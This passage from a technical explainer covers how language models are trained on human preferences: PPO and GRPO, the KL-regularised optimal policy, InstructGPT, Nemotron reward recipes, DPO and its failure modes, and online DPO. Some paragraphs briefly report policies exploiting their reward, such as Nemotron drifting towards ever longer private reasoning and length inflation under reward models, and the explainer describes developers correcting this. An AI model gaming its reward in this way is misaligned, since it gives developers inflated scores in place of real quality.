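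This finer credit requires another large network, the value function, which PPO has to train alongside the policy. Lambert counts four models in PPO (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function). Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value function from a copy of the reward model. GRPO saves memory by doing without a value function, but it has to sample several responses to every prompt.

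Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between scores, which are often noise. If the four scores were 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, GRPO would give the same advantages, although the reward model now scores the responses almost equally. When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as is common in GRPO, the division also changes the penalty's weight relative to the reward. The effective coefficient for a prompt is β times the standard deviation of its scores, so the penalty here has a tenth of the weight it had with the original scores. Some developers leave the division out. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs that subtract the group mean without rescaling and use no KL penalty.

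Both algorithms usually have a second safeguard, called clipping. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response, and limits how much the algorithm can gain by changing that ratio $\rho$:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one batch, but thousands of small clipped steps can still take it very far from the reference model. The KL penalty limits this total movement since the start of training.

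### The best policy the objective allows

The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, it is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the score can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives one:

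$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Multiplying each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, then dividing by $Z$ so that the results sum to 1, gives a policy $\pi^*$. The objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

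Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which total 2.79, and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| β | First response (score 0) | Second (score 1) | Third (score 2) | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
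| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Each additional point of score requires more KL divergence as β falls. Going from the reference model to β = 1 raises the average score by 0.65 points and the KL divergence by 0.32 nats. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds another 0.41 points and 0.59 nats. In all but the last row, the total gain in score over the reference model is about 1.1 times the square root of the KL divergence. Anthropic's team found an approximately linear relation between these two quantities during much of their training. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy changes the average score in proportion to its size, but changes the KL divergence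 in proportion to its square.

The solution depends only on the differences between scores, divided by β. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores.

Under this formula, a small β can turn a narrow majority preference into near-uniform behaviour, even when the reward model represents that preference accurately. The divided population described earlier chose A over B 58% of the time, which gave A a lead of 0.32 points. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, the best policy writes A 58% of the time, matching the population's choices. With β = 0.1, it writes A 96% of the time.

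A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score. A one-in-a-million response must score 13.8 points higher at β = 1, or 1.4 points higher at β = 0.1, to become as likely as a response that the reference model almost always writes. This helps protect against strange text that happens to score well, but it equally holds back excellent responses that the reference model would almost never write.

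We can't compute the policy directly from the formula, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. PPO and GRPO instead use sampled responses to move the policy towards $\pi^*$, and they normally stop well short of it. They can't reinforce a response the policy never generates.

### InstructGPT's results

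InstructGPT was the first large demonstration of this objective on everyday requests. In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's outputs to GPT-3's. This fell to 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt also contained examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. On tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it was no better on tests of social bias.

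Training against the score doesn't explain all of this, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that results improved with better prompts, then with supervised fine-tuning, and then with PPO. The evaluators came from the same pool as the training labellers, but a separate group that had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

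Training on the score had a cost. The policy got worse on some public language benchmarks, a loss that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls an "alignment tax". The remedy was to mix in ordinary next-token training on some of GPT-3's original data:

$$\text{RL objective} \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This removed most of the loss and hardly changed labellers' preferences. OpenAI found it worked better than raising the KL coefficient. A plausible reason is that the KL penalty measures drift only on the reinforcement learning prompts, which came mainly from customers, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts don't exercise.

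OpenAI's procedure used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, so the company described it as drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. That description fits an objective that reweights the reference model's own responses.

### Retraining the reward model every week

The Pong experiments had shown that a reward model needs new comparisons as the policy's behaviour changes. In 2022 Anthropic's team therefore kept updating its reward model with comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

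The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from a 52-billion-parameter model not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Another 52,000 came from a system that usually sampled 16 responses and used an early reward model to choose among them. Crowdworkers then produced 22,000 more over about five weeks by talking to policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week. In each round, the team trained a new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, then trained a new policy against it. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team used several versions at once to collect more diverse data.

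The final reward model was right on 74% of test comparisons from the first source, 70% from the second and 67% from the last. Improving responses would explain the decline, since two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on the refreshed data. To check that the extra data wasn't the only reason, the team trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used 44,000 comparisons from the first source, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but the crowdworkers had changed over the project and their work had probably improved, so the later comparisons may also have had better labels.

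Crowdworkers preferred the final policy's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. The Anthropic team warned against treating this as a measure of performance on real tasks. The policy improved less during training than the reward model's scores predicted, an early sign of the decline in quality that heavy optimisation can cause.

### Combining learned scores with checks

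*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, checks by a program and rubrics as sources of reward for reinforcement learning.

GRPO makes it easy to train on tasks with different kinds of scores together. If 4 of 16 attempts at a maths problem pass a check, the passes get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures get −0.58. Sixteen essays rated from 1 to 5 by a judge get advantages of similar size, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which removes the units.

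When every attempt at a prompt passes or every attempt fails, a pass/fail check gives them all an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so they provide a signal for every prompt, even when the differences between attempts are mostly noise.

### NVIDIA's recipes from Nano to Super

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained an open model with checked rewards, then with a preference-trained judge, then with checked rewards again. The first and last stages covered mathematics, coding, multiple-choice science questions, output formats, instruction following, long documents and tool use. The checked rewards also relied partly on judgement, since language models graded the long-document tasks and some of the instruction-following ones.

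The preference stage used a generative judge with 235 billion parameters instead of a conventional reward model, because earlier studies had found that such judges generalise better and are harder to exploit. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and gives a comparison from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

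$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |P_{1}-G_{1}| - |P_{2}-G_{2}| - |P_{r}-G_{r}|$$

where $P$ is the judge's prediction and $G$ the recorded label, for the first response, the second response and the comparison, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. If people rated two responses 4 and 2 with a comparison of 2, and the judge predicted 5, 2 and 1, its reward is −2. The judge therefore learns from ratings and preferences together.

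To train the policy, the developers sampled 16 responses to each prompt, arranged them in a circle and compared each with the next. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces position bias, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness ratings. If two responses get the same rating, the comparison score breaks the tie. For example, two responses rated 4 with a comparison score of 2 end up with 5.5 and 2.5. The tie-breaker can therefore separate equally rated responses by 3 points, which is more than the gap between responses rated 4 and 2.

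The judge saw only the final response, but the policy learned to write ever longer private reasoning first, since this wasn't penalized and sometimes improved the response. NVIDIA added a bonus for shorter reasoning and a penalty for longer reasoning, relative to the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses had reasoning of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments would be +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28 points. These sum to zero, so a prompt that needs long reasoning doesn't lower the whole group's reward. A similar adjustment applied to the length of the response itself, and the shortest response in a group could earn an extra 0.5 points if its quality was in the top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

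Conventional reward models have the same problem with length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained small Qwen3 policies on the raw score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and had to correct the resulting bias towards long responses.

NVIDIA has since varied the order of the stages and the method of comparison. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts preference training last, after checked rewards and a separate stage for software engineering. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) was trained on preferences first, then on multi-step tasks with tools. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returns to comparing every pair to get a cleaner signal.

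### Specialist teachers and rubrics

NVIDIA combined checked and learned rewards in a single stage when training Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that the system sent each response to the program or reward model for its task. The developers then trained several specialists from the resulting model, including one for reasoning, one for multi-step tasks and an "alignment teacher" for conversation. Only the alignment teacher learned mainly from preferences.

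The alignment teacher's reward differed from Nano's in two ways. The judge compared every response with one fixed response written by Google's Gemma 4 31B, instead of with another of the policy's responses. This holds all 16 responses to the same standard without adding comparisons, but the results probably become less informative once the policy nearly always beats Gemma. The reward was also the average of ratings on separate criteria instead of one overall rating, which made the learned score a kind of rubric.

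The developers then transferred the specialists' abilities to a single student model. The student writes a response, and the relevant teacher supplies a reward for every token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.1, the token's advantage is 0.69. This training minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Maximising the KL-regularised score also minimises the divergence of the policy from $\pi^*$. Nobody can compute $\pi^*$, but a trained teacher can give its probability for any token. No reward model scores the student at this stage. Human preferences affect the student through the alignment teacher, which supplied the reward for 20% of prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

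Companies other than NVIDIA also use this design. Lambert traces it to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among the other models that use it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's 2026 reports as signs that rubrics, generative judges and programs all have a practical role in large-scale training.

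Rubrics are most useful where a task has some requirements that are easy to state and others that aren't. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* gives an example from training on tool use. The basic reward is $c$, the share of required criteria that the policy met, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If the policy breaks a rule about what it may change, or causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. A policy that meets 80% of the criteria normally earns 0.80, but with an unrequested side effect it earns −0.05. Meeting the remaining criteria would raise the reward only to 0, so the policy can't make up for the side effect that way.

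The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite solutions and rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

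## Direct alignment: learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct alignment trains the policy on preference pairs with a supervised loss, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. It needs two models, the policy and the reference model, instead of PPO's four, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

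### Deriving the loss

The best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the score. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the score difference that the Bradley–Terry loss uses:

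$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown best policy and inserting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

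$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a different formula for the score. The new score is the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

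The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. In the earlier example with three responses, the implicit reward preserves the differences between the original scores. The table uses the best policy for β = 1.

| Response | Original score | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
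| First | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Third | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Each implicit reward is lower than the original score by 1.03, the logarithm of $Z$ (2.79), so neighbouring responses are still 1 point apart. The shift doesn't matter, because comparisons don't determine the zero point for a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every score function equals some policy's implicit reward, except for a constant shift for each prompt.

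### What the loss does in training

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log probability of a chosen response by 4 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. The implicit rewards are now 0.4 and −0.6, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss would also be 0.31 if the chosen response had fallen by 6 nats and the rejected one by 16, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

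The gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with a weight of

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_r) - \hat{r}(x,y_c)\big)$$

Training gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, as it does with an ordinary reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, training could ruin the model's text.

The DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence,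 even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's output.

DPO was competitive in these results, but the comparison depends on how well the PPO runs were set up. For general dialogue, the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than its base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO. DPO roughly matched this baseline.

### When DPO and RLHF give the same policy

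The derivation suggests that DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which real training meets to different degrees.

RLHF and DPO both assume the Bradley–Terry model, so preference cycles and divided populations cause problems for both, though perhaps not equally. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if the assumed model is wrong by a small amount γ, DPO's error is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². With γ at 0.08, these errors are on the order of 0.08 and 0.006. The proof assumes that some available reward model comes within about γ² of the true scores, and much of RLHF's advantage follows from that assumption. If the reward model is too small, both methods degrade at similar rates.

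The comparisons also have to cover the responses the policy might produce. Suppose the data for the three-response example compare only the first two responses. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 1 to 1.63 but doesn't constrain the third response's probability. The policies (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.99) have the same loss. In RLHF the second policy would incur a KL penalty of 1.54 nats times β, because the algorithm measures the penalty on the policy's own responses. RLHF can still go wrong, since the reward model has to extrapolate a score for the third response, but the penalty limits the effect of a bad score. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that DPO needs broader coverage than online methods for this reason.

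Some criticisms of DPO also apply to RLHF, because the two share an objective. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only with a good reference model, because DPO improves responses relative to the reference model and doesn't ensure that the policy favours what people prefer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.5, and people choose the preferred one 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO's solution still produces the worse response 18 times as often as the preferred one. The formula for RLHF's optimal policy gives the same ratio, and with β = 0.1 both would produce the preferred response about 440 times as often as the other. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding explicit constraints to the RLHF objective.

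In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can improve a reference model on prompts where it is poor without making it worse on prompts where it is already ideal. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time and the reference model already writes A 73% of the time, DPO with β = 1 raises the model's rate to 88%. This is a fault if the policy's variety should match people's, as Hu and colleagues want, but an improvement if the developer wants the most popular response. RLHF's exact solution is also 88%, so switching to RLHF wouldn't help. Their alternative, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and penalises departures from the reference model directly.

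The assumption that most clearly separates DPO from RLHF is about what the models can represent. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of scores, the policy can represent the optimum, and training finds it. The original derivation of DPO makes a stronger assumption, that the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and changing them to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many other responses.

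### A policy that can't express the true reward

In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that when no setting of the policy's parameters has the true reward as its implicit reward, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards the policy can express. It picks the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Changing the mix of pairs can therefore change the policy, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

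Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it writes all three equally often. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are

$$(\beta\theta,\; -\beta\theta,\; 0)$$

The policy can raise the first response above the third only by pushing the second below the third. The true rewards put both the first and the second above the third, and no value of θ can do that.

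Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first should lead by 1 point, so with β = 1 the loss is lowest at θ = 1. The implicit rewards become 1, −1 and 0, and the policy favours the second-best response and produces the best one least often. Gopalan and colleagues prove this result for large β. The table uses β = 1, where the same reversal occurs and the changes are easier to see.

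| Training | θ | Probabilities (true rewards 2, 3, 1) | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only first against third | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, only first against second | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 |

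If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third responses make up more than about 65% of the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end up with a lower average reward than the reference model, because keeping the reference model unchanged is always an option and incurs no penalty.

The reversal is more serious than likelihood displacement, a known side effect in which DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely but lowers the probability of the rejected one more. Displacement preserves the correct order, but in the reversal the policy learns the wrong order for the best two responses, even though the reference model already covers all three equally well.

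The example proves that DPO can fail in this way with perfect data. But a policy with one parameter is an extreme case, so it provides little evidence about how often a network with billions of parameters fails this way.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data its own adjustable number, δ, which the loss adds to the implicit reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_c) + \delta_c - \hat{r}(x,y_r) - \delta_r\big)$$

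Left alone, these numbers could explain every preference by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty prevents this. For $n$ preference pairs, with the sum running over all $2n$ responses, it is

$$\lambda \left\| \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i} \delta_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) \right\|^2$$

The gradient in the sum measures how each response's probability changes with the parameters. The penalty is zero when the terms containing the δ values add up to zero. The δ values can then account for only the part of the reward that RLHF couldn't have acted on through a small change to the policy.

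In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the penalty is zero only if the first two responses have the same δ. The true rewards then split in just one way, apart from a constant shift:

$$(2, 3, 1) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (2.5,\, 2.5,\, 1)$$

The first part is the implicit reward for θ = −0.5 with β = 1, so the policy favours the best response. The answer doesn't depend on which pair is most common, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. The RLHF solution is θ = −1.00, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but not far enough. AuxDPO's derivation uses an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays near the reference model.

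To test the method on language models, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model got 25.4% right, DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO reached 52.0%, a smaller gap. AuxDPO also beat two other variants of DPO in nearly every test across three models.

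AuxDPO clearly improves on DPO in these experiments, but they don't include two-stage RLHF, so they can't show that the gains come from moving closer to the RLHF solution. The extra numbers might also help in a more ordinary way, such as by reducing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

### Is a DPO-trained policy a good reward model?

Every policy trained with DPO also defines a score, so a developer could use it to grade responses without training an explicit reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two kinds of score. They trained both kinds of model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The two differed only in how they computed the score. The explicit reward model used an added output layer, and the implicit one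 used β times the log-probability ratio.

The table gives average ranking accuracy for two training sets, UltraFeedback and a set of mathematics problems. For the UltraFeedback "new wording" tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The "new wording" tests for mathematics used problems from another benchmark.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
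| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward models did better when the wording changed but the subject didn't. The implicit reward did as well or better when the subject changed, and was 10 points better for models trained on UltraFeedback. After training on mathematics, neither was much better than chance at judging chat and code.

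In a smaller experiment that isolated the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. The explicit reward models and the implicit reward both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still right every time, while the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit reward almost always score the wrong response higher when the wording changed.

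The cause is that a language model's next-token probabilities must sum to 1. If training makes the chosen response "Yes" more likely, "Sure" may become less likely, and its implicit reward then falls even though it means the same thing. Tokens don't compete this way in an explicit reward model. Its output layer computes a score from the hidden state, so if "Yes" and "Sure" produce similar hidden states, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

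Razin and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting where every response is one token and training changes only the last layer. The implicit reward's accuracy is then exactly at chance on pairs of tokens that weren't in the training data, however good the hidden states are. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones. Real training changes the whole network, but the experiments fit the same pattern.

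They also tested a rival explanation, that the implicit reward is less accurate because its model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. After training on correct and incorrect routes, a model with 1 billion parameters ranked new pairs with an accuracy of 0.993 using its implicit reward, compared with 0.980 for the explicit reward model. The implicit reward model didn't generate a single correct cycle, even for networks from its training data.

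This can happen because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability. To put a correct response 1 point ahead with β = 0.1, training only has to multiply the ratio of its probability to the incorrect response's by about 22,000. If the reference model gives the correct response a probability of $10^{-20}$, training can raise it to $2 \times 10^{-16}$ and so give the response a high score, but the policy will still almost never write it.

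### Labelling fresh pairs with a reward model

DPO as first proposed is offline, so it trains on a fixed set of response pairs. As the policy changes, its own responses resemble those pairs less and less. Online direct alignment keeps the DPO loss but makes new pairs during training. The policy generates two or more responses to a prompt, a judge or reward model compares them, and the policy trains on the resulting preferences. This brings back a separate grader, but only to label responses, so training still doesn't need PPO or a value function.

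*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early version by Guo and colleagues (2024), called online AI feedback. At each step, the current policy generates two responses and a language model chooses between them. The method works with DPO's loss or similar ones. A choice doesn't show how much better one response is, so in *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask the AI judge for a score and use it to weight supervised training on the policy's own responses. They report that AI scores matched human judgments more often than AI choices did, and that their method beat both online AI feedback and online RLHF.

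*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) compared offline DPO, PPO and online DPO on four artificial tasks in which a formula gave the true reward. All three methods started with 50,000 preference pairs, and PPO and online DPO used a fixed reward model trained on those pairs. The policies were small, with 1.3 billion parameters for the arithmetic task and 125 million for the other three.

| Task (higher is better) | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
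| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use many different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Use words from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Write text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Solve arithmetic step by step | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

Online DPO won on all four tasks, while PPO and offline DPO each beat the other on two. Using fresh comparison pairs seems to have mattered more here than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

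The fixed reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the original data. On most tasks, its accuracy on the policy's newest responses fell during training, and at some points it was near 50%, no better than guessing. D2PO addresses this by collecting some of its trusted labels later, as the policy trains. The reward model labels most of the new pairs. At intervals, the system sends a small number of pairs, usually those on which the reward model is least certain, to the trusted source of preferences and trains both the reward model and the policy on the resulting labels. On the word-list task, D2PO needed about 100 of these later labels to reach a score that required 300 when the policy learned only from trusted labels. On arithmetic, it was unclear whether D2PO reduced the number of labels needed.

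A separate model trained with DPO labelled pairs about as well as an explicit reward model. This fits less well with Razin and colleagues' results, though here the grader kept getting new labels on the kind of text it had to judge. When the policy itself was the grader, it failed to learn on two of the four tasks and did poorly on a third, probably because its own mistaken labels fed back into its later judgements.

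In a more realistic chat setting, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and 500 later labels from GPT-4, D2PO reached a higher reward than online DPO with a fixed reward model. D2PO did not consistently do better on AlpacaEval 2, so the evidence for it outside the artificial tasks is weak.

### Why online training helps

There is a good theoretical argument that online training shouldn't improve on offline DPO when its reward model is trained on the same pairs. Sampling new responses adds no human judgements, because the reward model labels them using only what it learned from the original pairs. Training the reward model can also lose some of the information in those pairs, and it can't add any. Offline DPO uses the pairs directly and takes far less compute.

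Swamy and colleagues tested this argument on Reddit summaries, keeping everything else as constant as they could. Offline and online runs started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model and used the DPO loss with the same settings. For the online runs, they trained an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs, sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, and made a new pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. GPT-4o judged the results, and online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data, and a second pass of offline DPO didn't close it. One round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

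They then looked for the cause. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) had concluded that the policy's own responses are valuable in themselves, but Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, given where the labels come from. Better control of the KL divergence can't fully explain the gap, because both runs used the same form of regularisation. If extra samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of training examples hardly changed the win rate. The reward model didn't need more varied data than the policy either, since online training still helped when all the original pairs came from a single policy.

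Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to assess the finished text, while a policy has to determine at every token which continuations can still lead to a good summary. With limited data, training can therefore find a good, simple reward model more easily than a good policy, and online training then searches only for policies that score well under such a reward model. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

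If this explanation is right, the gap should close when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, online DPO improved on offline DPO by about 1 point at most. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging by that measure requires knowing the human summary, so it is no easier than writing the summary out. In this test, online training gave no improvement.

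Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle result limits this explanation. It shows that a model can learn to judge answers through its implicit reward without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing can't by itself make the implicit reward inaccurate. They accept that this difficulty may still explain why online training produces better policies, but suggest that relying on particular tokens also makes the implicit reward inaccurate. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models ranked unseen pairs from the same data better than implicit ones, and that the more accurate models were also better at choosing among a policy's responses.

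Neither explanation fits all the results. Reliance on particular tokens should also hurt two-word summaries, yet the online advantage almost disappeared there. The difficulty of writing doesn't explain why rewording a response reverses the implicit reward's ranking. Both causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary with the task.

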